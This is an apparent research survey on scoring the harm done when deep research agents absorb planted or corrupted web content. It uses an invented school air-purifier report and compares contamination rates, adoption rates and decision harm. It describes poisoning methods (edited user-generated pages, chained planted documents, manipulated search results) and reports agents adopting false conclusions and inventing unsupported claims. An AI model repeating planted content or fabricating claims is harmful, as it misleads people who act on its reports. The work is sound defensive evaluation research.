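# Measuring harm from corrupted AI reports by the role each claim plays in the argument

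## AI research reports and why counting false claims is not enough

A research agent, also called a deep research agent, is an AI system that researches a question by searching the web and reading what it finds, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples, while STORM and gpt-researcher are open-source. People use these reports for medical, financial and policy questions, and often base decisions on them.

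Some of the pages an agent reads are wrong, and some people write false pages so that agents will repeat them. A claim in the finished report is contaminated if it carries content from a planted or corrupted source. Researchers want to measure how much damage this does to a report. The share of claims that are contaminated is the obvious measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the report's advice still holds.

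### From a question to a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of page titles, addresses and snippets. A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent switches between searching and fetching until it stops, and a language model then writes the report from the documents the agent has gathered.

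The agent follows a plan when it searches. Suppose a school district asks whether it should buy air purifiers. The agent might break the question into subtasks: whether purifiers reduce illness, what they cost, and how other schools have fared. It searches and drafts a short sub-report for each subtask, then joins the drafts. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recursive version in which every sub-report can also lead to new subtasks and another round of searching, so that early findings shape later questions.

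This feedback gives false material more influence than it has in a system that fetches a few passages once and answers from them. The planner typically looks at a first batch of documents before choosing subtasks. If a manufacturer's page in that batch presents ozone as the key to clean classrooms, the agent may plan a whole subtask on ozone, whose searches will tend to return the manufacturer's other pages. Pan and colleagues built sets of documents to exploit this weakness. Each document contains reasoning that leads to a false claim and uses the previous documents' conclusions as premises, so the set looks like agreement among several sources.

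Planting the text requires no special access. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents answering different questions on one topic repeatedly retrieve the same few pages, many of them Reddit threads or Wikipedia entries that anyone can add to. One open agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a set of product comparisons. Anyone who adds a sentence to such a page can reach many reports without knowing what users asked, and in the researchers' tests the added text often reached the reports. False claims can also enter without an attacker, as when Google's AI Overviews, a search-summary feature, recommended glue in pizza sauce after picking up an eleven-year-old Reddit joke.

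Agents could in principle catch false claims by comparing sources. Yu and colleagues list the failure to do so among the typical errors of research agents: the agent relies on a source it found early or one that was prominent, leaves the conflict with other sources unresolved, and includes an unverified claim in the report. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* that later steps sometimes build on content the agent fabricated earlier, so not every false claim in a report comes from a false page.

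### Splitting a text into claims

Long text is hard to grade as true or false because it usually contains both true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. It therefore splits each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a trusted source, here Wikipedia. A text's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports. A model's score is the average across its texts, excluding refusals.

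Human annotators applied this method to AI-written biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic versions, the best of which came within two percentage points of the human scores. The AI systems tested are long out of date, but most methods now in use derive from this one.

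Min and colleagues state that the score rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies partly because these assumptions hold reasonably well for them. Equal weight is sensible for a biography because, unlike a report that recommends a purchase, it has no conclusion for its facts to support. It would be hard to say, for example, whether a person's birthplace or occupation matters more.

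The successors changed how they extract and check claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE searches the web instead of relying on one fixed source, VeriFastScore extracts and checks claims in roughly a single model pass, and FaStFact skips unnecessary searches. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) first sets aside claims that nobody could plausibly prove true or false, then checks the rest. The counting mostly stayed the same. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes the common view of an answer in this line of work as "a flat list of independent boolean fact-checks".

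*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the factual accuracy of research agents' reports. A program splits each report into segments and extracts the statements that involve numbers, events, dates, places or people. A second agent searches the web for evidence on each statement and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The report's score is the number of right statements divided by the number of all statements. Across 900 reports from nine commercial systems, Manus scored highest, with 82.3% of its statements right. *MiroEval* (2026) draws on the same procedure.

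*DR³-Eval* (2026) instead pairs each claim with its source and reports the share of pairs in which the source supports the claim. This measure has a serious gap when sources are contaminated, because a claim that an agent copies faithfully from a planted page is supported by that page and so passes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) criticize citation checks in general for the same reason, and add that these checks miss claims without a citation.

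Verdicts on claims can be unreliable even with a better procedure. Huang and colleagues note that one report may hold hundreds of claims and that a single hard one can take hours to settle. They gave PhD-level specialists claims from reports in the specialists' own fields, mixed with hidden test claims whose answers the researchers knew. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. This rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence from AI checkers. The researchers also had to choose which claims the experts would check, and they sampled the important and risky ones. People who check reports therefore already treat some claims as more important than others when they plan the work, but the usual score does not reflect that judgement.

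### The purifier report

An invented example makes the difficulty easy to see. The school district's agent has delivered a report that comes down to ten claims.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| C | The district should buy an air purifier for every classroom. |
| I | Purifiers reduce absence. |
| P1 | A trial found 20% fewer sick days. |
| P2 | Absences fell in a neighbouring district that installed them. |
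| A | The purchase is affordable. |
| L1 | Each unit costs $300 a year. |
| L2 | There are 400 classrooms and $150,000 to spend. |
| F | Classroom air is the main front in child health. |
| D | The maker was founded in 1998. |
| S | Run the ozone setting during lessons. |

C is the answer to the district's question. It depends on I, that purifiers do some good, and on A, that the district can pay for them. P1 and P2 support I. A follows from L1 and L2 together, because 400 units at $300 each cost $120,000, which is $30,000 under budget.

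Now suppose L1 is contaminated. A seller planted the $300 figure on a forum, and the real cost is $500 a year. The purchase would then cost $200,000, leaving the district $50,000 short, so the recommendation no longer holds. The contamination rate (contaminated claims divided by all claims) is one in ten, or 10%.

Suppose instead that L1 is correct and D is contaminated, so the report gives the wrong founding year for the maker, 2003. The district buys the same purifiers for the same reasons at the same price. The contamination rate is again 10%.

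The contamination rate counts claims that carry the planted content, so a false price does not add A or C to the count, since neither repeats the price. A careful checker could instead count three bad claims and report 30%, because the false price also makes A false and leaves C without support. There is some precedent for this in the *FActScore* study, where annotators set some facts aside as irrelevant because they depended on an earlier unsupported fact, and those facts counted against the score. An automatic checker that looks up each claim separately would not help much, since no web page settles what this particular district can afford. A tool that extracts only statements with numbers, events, dates, places or people would probably keep P1, P2, L1, L2 and D and drop the recommendation. A false L1 or a false D would then score the same 20%.

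The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the district. If only L1 is false, adding ten true sentences about the maker's history lowers the rate from 10% to 5%, though the district is still $50,000 short. In the original report, splitting L2 into two facts, one about classrooms and one about money, as an atomic splitter would, lowers the rate for one false claim from 10% to 9.1%.

Knowing which claim is false is not enough either. The budget covers 400 units at up to $375 each. If the true price were $340, L1 would be just as false, but the purchase would still fit the budget.

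S poses a different problem. No other claim depends on it, so the case for buying purifiers stands without it. But a school that followed the instruction would expose children to ozone, which irritates the lungs. Any measure that replaces the equal count has to handle S sensibly, as well as L1 and D.

### How far the problem reaches in practice

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real model output in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They collected 6,733 questions, had a language model answer each in a paragraph, and then had it falsify the piece of information that mattered most to the question. For example, an altered answer to the question of how many planets the solar system has might say nine and leave the surrounding detail unchanged. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell from 82.6 to 76.6, a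 small drop for getting the answer wrong. When they deleted the key information instead of falsifying it, the score did not fall.

A cruder alternative is to check only whether a text contains any error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a response contains any factual error and whether the model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged in an earlier model's answer. The any-error measure again treats L1 and D alike. It also works poorly for long reports, because if each of 200 claims had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 87% of reports would contain at least one error.

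Testing only for major errors can change which model looks better. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, slightly less than GPT-4o's 12.9%. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This is weak evidence that o3's mistakes were worse, because its responses contained roughly nine claims each, compared with eight for GPT-4o, and that difference alone could produce a gap of this size.

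Counting all false claims equally is simple and requires no judgement about which claims matter. If errors fall on claims at random, then over many similar reports a system with twice the error rate will also get about twice as many crucial claims wrong, so equal counting may be good enough for a model's ordinary mistakes. Planted errors aren't random, because a seller who wants the district to buy has reason to falsify the price or the trial but not the founding date. Two systems with the same contamination rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they mislead readers, and a defence that removes harmless contamination but leaves the false price in place would look like a success under equal counting.

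The obvious fix is to give each contaminated claim a severity weight, a number that sets how much it adds to the report's score. We then have to decide what to weight by, how to calculate the weight so that two people scoring the same report get the same figure, and how to know that the weight is right. Pan and colleagues weight by the type of claim in a score they call PRISM. One could also weight by a claim's importance to the question asked, or by its place in the reasoning, which can be shown in an argument map, a diagram of which claims support which. Wanner and colleagues, who had labelled and ranked claims by importance, concede that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from". Weights of 8 for L1 and 1 for D look reasonable, but so do 5 and 2. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the score, such as whether people who read the report with the false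 price go on to buy purifiers that the district cannot afford.

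## What makes a claim contaminated

Evaluators must decide which claims are contaminated before they can weight them. There are three plausible tests. Under a falsity test, a claim is contaminated if it is false. Under an origin test, it is contaminated if it contains content from a planted or corrupted source. Under a counterfactual test, it is contaminated if it would be missing from the report had the source been clean.

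The planted price in the purifier report is contaminated under all three tests. The $300 figure is false, it came from the seller's forum post, and without the post the agent would presumably have reported the real price of $500. Other claims are contaminated under one test but not another. Studies of research agents use different tests, so two studies that both report a rate of 30% may be measuring different things.

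### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Is the claim false? | Does it come from a corrupted source? | Would it be missing if the source were clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's post gives the maker's correct founding year, and the report repeats it (D). | No | Yes | Only if no other page supplied it |
| The agent makes up the fall in absences in a neighbouring district (P2). | Yes | No | Probably not |
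| The report adopts the seller's view that classroom air is the main front in child health (F), but leaves out the invented survey behind it. | Hard to say | Depends on how strict the matching is | Perhaps |
| The seller's pages push a real trial that found no benefit out of the search results. | No claim to test | No claim to test | No claim to test |

Planted pages contain both true and false statements. The origin test counts both, and so does PRISM, in which a language model marks a report claim as infected if it matches any claim in the planted documents (people agreed with the model on 94.7% of 300 claims). True statements are counted because they can mislead by omission. A seller could truthfully report that absences fell at one school and leave out nine schools where they didn't, and a falsity test would find nothing wrong. However, a report that took only harmless, correct facts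 from a planted page can also get a high contamination rate.

Research agents invent some claims, so a study that plants a page and then counts every false claim in the report will attribute some of the agent's own mistakes to the page. Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to make agents invent claims. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited a document that did not support them. Some of these claims may still be true, but many will be false.

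A claim can also be the agent's own work and still depend on planted material. For example, the agent used the planted price to conclude that the district can afford the purchase (A). This claim is not contaminated under the origin test, but it is under the counterfactual test, because an agent with the real price would not have written it.

The seller's slant is the hardest case to settle by matching text. When Pan and colleagues had people check PRISM's matches, the reviewers counted one claim as infected because it kept the planted interpretation, that reusable rockets were a defensive response to regulatory pressure, even though it lacked most of the planted detail. They did not count a claim that advanced packaging makes up 30–40% of the cost of using chiplets, which are small chips combined into one processor. It fitted the planted story that chiplets are expensive, but the figure was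 not in the planted documents. Of the nine cases that reviewers marked as borderline, seven ended up as not infected. Each ruling is defensible, but together they show that the origin test is least precise for interpretations. Slant can also change form during research. In the same experiments, agents that did two or more rounds of research tended to drop the overt framing and keep the planted content as ordinary-looking statements of fact.

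If a true finding never reaches the report, there is no claim to test. This happens when planted pages compete with genuine ones for limited space. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave agents lists of ten search results in which manipulated pages replaced one or three real ones. Pan and colleagues also kept the number of documents fixed, so each planted document displaced a genuine one, and PRISM does not count that loss. Agents can also lose evidence after they have retrieved it. Zhan and colleagues scored six agents from 0 to 1 on how far they passed over relevant material in favour of less relevant material, and the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.48.

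The origin test is the best starting point for a severity score. A checker who has the planted text can apply it to a single report, and it does not attribute the agent's own errors to a source. The checker can then record separately whether each contaminated claim is false. But the test works only where someone knows which text is corrupt. Researchers running an experiment know this because they wrote the text, but a school district reading a real report does not. The test also does not detect lost findings or claims like A, which require a comparison with a clean run.

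### Comparing a clean run with a corrupted run

In a paired run, researchers put the same question to the same agent twice, once with clean sources and once with corrupted ones. What they learn depends on what differs between the runs. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes an early comparison in which an agent answered yes-or-no questions with and without a search tool. With search, the agent was usually more inclined to approve of risky medical treatments. This comparison measured the effect of all the search results, including good pages, so the researchers ran separate tests to isolate the effect of unreliable pages. Chen and colleagues changed less between runs. They ran each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology under six kinds of manipulated search results and once with unmanipulated results.

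A difference between the two reports may not come from the corruption, because research agents rarely write the same report twice. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent one cybersecurity question ten times and compared the names of organisations, products, techniques and so on in the reports. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median overlap was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses.

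A typical report in that study named 162 distinct things. If two reports of that length have an overlap of 0.12, they share about 35 names, and each has about 127 that the other lacks. A rule that treats everything missing from the clean report as contaminated would then flag nearly four in five names even if neither report were corrupted. These figures come from one system and one question, and the overlap was much higher for well-known groups such as state actors than for software products. Two different addresses can also carry the same information, so the citation figure overstates how much the reports differ. Even so, the overlap would have to be several times higher before comparing a single pair of reports could identify contaminated claims.

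Some of the variation comes from the search engine. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same Google query, sent twice in quick succession, returned noticeably different results, and that the results differed more after a week. Researchers can remove this source of variation by saving search results and replaying them. Replaying works only for saved queries, so an agent that words its query differently may need a live search, as sometimes happened in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

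The rest of the variation comes from the agent. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness: how the agent words its searches, how it summarises what it finds, and how it reasons from the summaries. They made one step random at a time and kept the others fixed. Randomness in the reasoning and randomness early in the run contributed most to differences between the final reports. Changes meant to make the agent steadier reduced the variation by 22% on average.

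The remedy is to run each condition many times and compare how often a claim appears. Suppose the district's agent runs 20 times with clean sources and 20 times with the seller's pages added. F, the claim about child health, appears in 6 of the clean reports (30%) and 12 of the corrupted ones (60%), so the corruption seems to make F more common. But if the seller's pages never prevent F from appearing, about half of the corrupted reports that contain it would have contained it anyway, and we can't tell which ones from the reports themselves. The counterfactual test can therefore estimate a probability for a kind of claim, but it can't establish whether the corruption caused a particular sentence in a particular report. It also needs many runs. With 20 in each condition, the standard error of the 30-point difference is about 15 points, so chance could plausibly explain a good part of it.

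Repeated runs reveal lost findings, which neither of the other tests can detect. If the trial that found no benefit appears in 15 of the clean reports and only 5 of the corrupted ones, the corruption has removed it from about half of the reports.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting something that no clean run would produce. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, simulated adding the name of an invented product or service to web pages that users can edit, without changing the live pages. They recorded separately whether the agent received the edited page, whether the report cited it, and whether the report mentioned the invented name. With one edited page per topic, three open agents received the page in 57–76% of runs. They mentioned the name in 22–37% of all reports, or 38–51% of reports for which the agent had received the page. This second share was 30–53% when the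 agents read full pages instead of short search snippets and the researchers edited three pages per topic. In a separate set of 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports mentioned an invented compound. No report mentioned the planted name unless the agent had received an edited page, so the origin test and the counterfactual test agree in these experiments.

The three measures also show why a citation is poor evidence of contamination. One agent, Co-STORM, cited the edited page in every report for which it received the page but mentioned the invented name in only about half of them, so counting citations would have roughly doubled the apparent damage.

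Comparing whole reports is too coarse to find what was planted, because one added recommendation barely changes the overall meaning of a long report. Zhang and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each corrupted report was to the clean report on the same question, with 1 meaning identical. The averages for the three agents were 0.86 to 0.89, higher than the 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic. The clean pairs answered different questions within a topic, which makes their scores somewhat lower, so two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline.

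A paired run also doesn't show how the corruption took effect. The seller's pages might supply false evidence for the report, or they might change what the agent decides to investigate. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues saved research plans from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then varied the number of planted documents while keeping the plan fixed. With the plan from the one-document runs, increasing the number of planted documents from one to five didn't change contamination. Using the plan from the five-document runs increased contamination even when only one planted document was present.

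### One verdict per report

An evaluator can ask once, for the whole report, whether the agent accepted the false conclusion, instead of marking individual claims. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with MisKnow-Agent, a system for testing research agents against misleading documents. For each of 100 research tasks, they fixed one false conclusion and checked by hand that it was false. The system produced 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. The researchers kept a document only if five AI models with web search had each identified it as misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents in the main experiments. The models could therefore recognise the documents as misleading when asked to check them, so an inability to do so cannot alone explain any adoption of the false conclusions.

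The false-conclusion adoption rate is the share of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. A report endorses the conclusion only if its own answer, summary or recommendation presents it as true or as the best-supported view. Quoting the conclusion, attributing it to a source, calling it uncertain or rejecting it does not count. A language model made these judgements, which matched human judgements on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

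With no misleading documents, the adoption rate was 0% for all six combinations of agent and model. One document raised the average to 54.7%. More documents added little, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. Gemini Deep Research, tested separately, rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. These figures are for the kind of document that agents adopted most often. With a less effective kind, the average for the six combinations was 37.5% instead of 61.0%.

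The timing of the documents affected adoption more than their number. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents arrived in the first set of search results, 44.2% when they could appear during later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report. In this last condition the researchers removed no genuine results, so the agents still had all the real evidence they had gathered. Adoption was probably lower when the documents arrived earlier because the agent had time to find evidence against the false claims. The first and last conditions give the cleaner comparison, because in the middle one the documents appeared only if they matched the agent's later searches.

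Zhu and colleagues also split the adoption rate into the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a misleading document and the share of those in which it adopted the document's conclusion. The agent WebThinker had similar adoption rates with two models, 55% with Intern-S1-Pro and 50% with Qwen3.5, but for different reasons. With Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved a misleading document in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76% of those. With Qwen3.5, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those. Better source filtering might help WebThinker considerably with Intern-S1-Pro, while with Qwen3.5 it needs to judge its evidence better.

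Judging whether a report endorses a claim has an advantage over counting claims. Suppose the purifier report gives a yearly cost of $300 from a forum post but notes that the maker's price list puts it at $500. A program that splits the report into claims and matches them to the planted text may well flag the $300, even though the report warned the district about it. The adoption rule correctly counts this as a success for the agent.

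The verdict covers only one conclusion, so it misses harm from anything else in the report. Suppose the seller's pages are meant to show that one brand is the best purifier for schools. The agent recommends purifiers without choosing a brand, but takes the $300 price from the same pages. A judge following the rule would record no adoption, and the district would still be $50,000 short. Or suppose the agent would recommend purifiers even with clean sources, but the corrupted report adds an invented trial (P1) as support. The conclusion is the same, but the district now has a false reason for it and may be far too confident in it. The judge would also miss the instruction to run the ozone setting during lessons (S), unless that were the conclusion being tested. The near-perfect agreement between the judge and people shows that the model applies the rule as people do, but not whether the rule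 captures the damage.

Chen and colleagues gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict on whether it recommended the attacker's product, which happened in 0.0% to 31.4% of cases, depending on the model. To measure some of what that verdict leaves out, they also scored from 0 to 1 how far the answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's goal. Under the most effective kind of manipulation, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the product still scored at least 0.3 higher than the answer from the clean run. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since 2.5–2.7% of answers moved as far under kinds of manipulation that almost never worked. Most of it looks like real influence, even though those answers were counted as failed attacks.

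Another option is to grade the reasoning. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) gives an answer 0 to 2 points for the quality and independence of its evidence. An answer scores 0 if, for example, it treats reposts of one text as independent sources. The rubric also covers whether the answer is as certain as its evidence allows. A grader using it could mark down the purifier report for relying on an invented trial even if the recommendation was sound.

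Partial shifts and evidence grades still give one number for the whole answer, so they cannot show whether the damage came from the price, the trial or the founding year. To show that, a checker has to mark whether each claim contains planted content, whether it is true, and whether the report endorses it. The judge in MisKnow-Agent already lists the planted claims that each report accepts as fact, but the adoption rate is calculated without that list.

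## What harm and severity mean for a report

A severity weight should reflect how bad a contaminated claim is, but a claim can be bad in at least four ways. It can damage the report's argument, change what the reader believes, change what the reader decides, or cause a real loss. The false price in the purifier report does all four. Other claims do only some, so a score that measures one kind of damage may be a poor guide to another.

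### Four kinds of damage

A false claim damages an argument when it takes away a reason for the conclusion. Whether it does so depends only on the text and the facts, so an evaluator can in principle work it out without any readers. Whether someone believes the claim also depends on the reader. A board member who already has a quote from the supplier will not believe that a purifier costs $300 a year, but the report's argument is just as damaged. A false belief may leave the decision unchanged, and a bad decision may cause no loss, for example if the supplier cancels the order.

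The table shows the likely effects of five contaminated claims, each considered separately. In the first row, the real price is $600 a year, more than the $500 used earlier, so 400 units cost $240,000, which exceeds the $150,000 budget.

| Contaminated claim | Argument for buying | Reader's beliefs | Reader's decision | Loss in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: $300 a year, really $600 | Fails | Wrong about the price and the budget | Orders 400 units it can't afford | $90,000 overspent |
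| L1: $300 a year, really $340 | Holds once corrected | Slightly wrong about the price | Unchanged | None |
| P1: an invented trial | Loses one of two supports | Too confident that purifiers work | Probably unchanged | Probably none |
| D: wrong founding year | Unaffected | Wrong about the maker | Unchanged | None |
| S: run the ozone setting during lessons | Unaffected | Wrong about safe use | Schools turn the setting on | Pupils breathe ozone |

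*Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) grades false claims about hurricanes and wildfires separately for believability and harmfulness, because an extraordinary claim might do great harm if people believed it, yet few people may believe it. The paper then combines the two grades into four severity categories. Likewise, a planted forum post that put the cost at $3 a year would distort the district's sums more than the $300 figure does, but the board would probably query it.

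### Decision harm

For someone who acts on a report, the decision is the most useful place to measure harm. Decision harm is the expected value of the choice made on the clean report minus that of the choice made on the corrupted report, with both judged by the true facts:

decision harm = V(choice on clean report) − V(choice on corrupted report)

V covers everyone the choice affects, so pupils' health counts as well as the budget. It is an expected value because nobody knows exactly how many sick days the purifiers will prevent.

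To work out the harm from the $600 price, suppose a purifier is worth $700 a year to the district in each classroom, and each dollar over budget does $1.50 of damage because schools must cancel existing plans. With the clean report, the board sees the real price and equips 250 classrooms. The benefit is $175,000 and the cost is the full $150,000 budget, for a net value of $25,000. With the corrupted report, the board orders 400 units and overspends by $90,000. The benefit rises to $280,000, but the cost is the $150,000 budget plus $135,000 of damage from the overspend, for a net value of −$5,000. The decision harm is the difference between the two net values, $30,000.

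We have to judge both choices by the true facts. The bad choice looks excellent under the corrupted report's figures, in which 400 units cost $120,000 and leave the district $160,000 better off.

The result also depends on who is reading. If four boards in ten checked the price before ordering and bought 250 units anyway, the average harm would be $18,000. If the real price were $340, which still fits the budget, the harm would be zero.

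Now suppose the price is right but P1 is false, because the seller invented the trial. The board still has the fall in absences next door (P2) and a purchase it can afford. If those are enough to persuade it, the board makes the same choice on both reports and the decision harm is zero. But P2 might also be false, and a board with no evidence might not buy. In that case the two false claims could do a lot of harm together, even though neither does any alone. Adding up a fixed weight for each claim can't reproduce this.

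Decision harm does not depend on luck. If the supplier goes out of business and refunds the order, the district loses nothing, but its choice was still $30,000 worse than the one it would otherwise have made. Decision harm is therefore a better basis for comparing research agents than actual losses, which depend on events unrelated to the report.

Decision harm is much harder to measure than argument damage. An evaluator needs a clean report for comparison, values that people may dispute, and experiments to find out what readers would do. A score based on the argument needs only the report and the facts. Such a score is best seen as a stand-in for decision harm, and how closely it matches that harm remains an empirical question.

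### Asides that could injure someone

The instruction to run the ozone setting (S) is the clearest case where argumentative role fails as a stand-in for harm. A score based purely on role gives S no weight. Decision harm does count the danger to pupils, as long as "choice" includes how schools run the machines as well as whether the district buys them. The stand-in can also fail in the opposite direction. P1 directly supports a main step in the argument, but making it false may not change anything the board does.

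A defender of role-based weights can reply that S needs a separate safety score. The district would use the role-based score to judge whether the case for buying still stands, and the safety score to judge whether anything in the report is dangerous to follow. The board could not tell from a single combined score whether to distrust the recommendation or the operating instructions. A separate score could also act as a veto, so that sound arguments could not make up for a dangerous instruction. As a precedent from translation, Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025) note in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* that industry quality checks include "showstopper" errors, where one serious defect outweighs many minor ones.

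Treating S as a conclusion in its own right, since it is advice, would not replace a second score. S would then have as large a role as the recommendation, but so would an instruction to dust the filters every month, and telling S apart from that instruction requires judging consequences. The same judgement is needed to decide what the safety score covers, since an overspend that leads a school to lose its nurse could also harm pupils. Using two scores is still a good reply, because they are more informative than one, but it means accepting that argumentative role alone does not measure severity.

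### Right conclusions from false premises

A false premise can also support a conclusion that happens to be right. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) sorts language models' answers to 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure into categories that include right and wrong conclusions from false premises and from incomplete ones. If purifiers do reduce absence but the seller invented the trial, the purifier report reaches a right conclusion from a false premise. If planted pages crowd out a real trial that found no benefit, the report may reach a wrong conclusion from incomplete premises.

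The study used three scores. Soundness is the share of premises without errors, accuracy is the share of questions with the right final answer, and correctness is the share of answers with no errors in any premise or the conclusion. GPT-4o, the best of the five models, scored 0.784 for soundness, 0.737 for accuracy and 0.445 for correctness. By these figures, about 40% of its right answers had at least one error in the reasoning.

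That is probably too high, because an automatic evaluator produced the figures. It classified GPT-4-turbo's faulty conclusions mainly as right conclusions drawn from false premises. People who checked 30 of that model's answers found one such case, and 11 in which false premises came with a wrong conclusion. The evaluator also reported errors in 4 of the 16 answers that people considered free of errors. Across the four models that people checked, false premises came with a right conclusion 9 times and a wrong one 59 times. The models are old and the sample is small, but false premises seem to have rarely come with a right conclusion.

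Decision harm is zero when the conclusion is right and the reader would have reached it anyway. This is a reasonable way to judge one purchase but a bad way to judge an agent, which may cite the same invented trial to a district where the purchase makes no sense. An evaluator should therefore record the false premise even when it did no harm. The correctness score does this, but it fails an answer for a single false premise, even an irrelevant one, so a wrong founding date would count as much as a wrong price.

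### How translation evaluators set weights

Translation evaluators have weighted errors by severity for years. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014, an annotator marks each error in a translation and gives it a type and a severity. Each severity level has a penalty, and the penalties add up to a score. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on the framework, gives default penalties of 0 for neutral errors, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for the most severe.

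The version common in research comes from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They gave minor errors 1 point and major errors 5, with 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. To choose the weight for major errors, they tried values from 1 to 10 while keeping minor errors at 1, and repeatedly resampled the data to see whether the ranking of translation systems stayed the same. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. They dropped the "critical" level because its meaning often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively.

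*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives minor, major and critical errors weights of 1, 5 and 10. These weights produced more stable rankings than the three other sets it tested on two resampled groups of 5,000 translations.

Stability is a weak reason to accept a weight. Ranking systems by the average length of their translations might also be very stable, but it would be a poor measure of quality. Neither test shows that a major error is five times as bad for a reader as a minor one. The weight matters because a text with one major error scores better than a text with seven minor errors if a major error counts for 5 points, but worse if it counts for 10, which Freitag and colleagues say the MQM standard recommended.

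MQM's developers let whoever applies the framework choose weights to suit the job (*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024). According to the tutorial, a metric is validated by how well it predicts experts' verdicts, and an error can be critical in one project and minor in another. The same is true of errors in research reports. A wrong price, for example, matters more to a district with $150,000 than to one with $1 million.

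Recent scales put more weight on how an error affects the reader. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) grades errors from 1 to 4, following guidelines from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Major errors start at 3, where the distortion misleads the reader. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reserves 4 and 5 mainly for errors that seriously distort the meaning or lead readers to misunderstand it. Both scales come close to measuring a change in belief, but neither covers what the reader would do as a result.

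Experts can also say directly how many errors they would accept. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would tolerate in texts of 1 to 20 pages, and told them not to calculate. The number they accepted rose with length, but more and more slowly. One client said that a single major error could fail a one-page sample, and that three or four, rather than seven, should fail a seven-page sample. These are gut feelings from a few organisations, but they are evidence against dividing errors by length, as the contamination rate does.

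Raters agree much less about individual passages than about average scores. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professional translators per language pair had similar workloads. Their average scores ranged from 15% below the mean to 23% above it for English to German, and from 29% below to 26% above for Chinese to English. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) reanalysed translations that three people had each annotated independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha for MQM scores was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

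They also measured how much two annotators agreed when marking errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. It rose only to 0.51 when severity was ignored, so much of the disagreement was about whether there was an error at all. The best language models scored 0.43 on major errors, close to the human figure, but only 0.17 on minor ones.

Clear rules seem to help human raters agree. Under a simpler scheme, annotators had to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or dialect. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and alpha between the human raters exceeded 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave those translations high scores.

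Lommel and colleagues argue that disagreement over short passages is inherent in language and that trained raters agree better on longer samples. This is somewhat reassuring for comparing whole systems but less useful for setting a severity weight, which has to apply to a single claim.

### How radiology evaluators set weights

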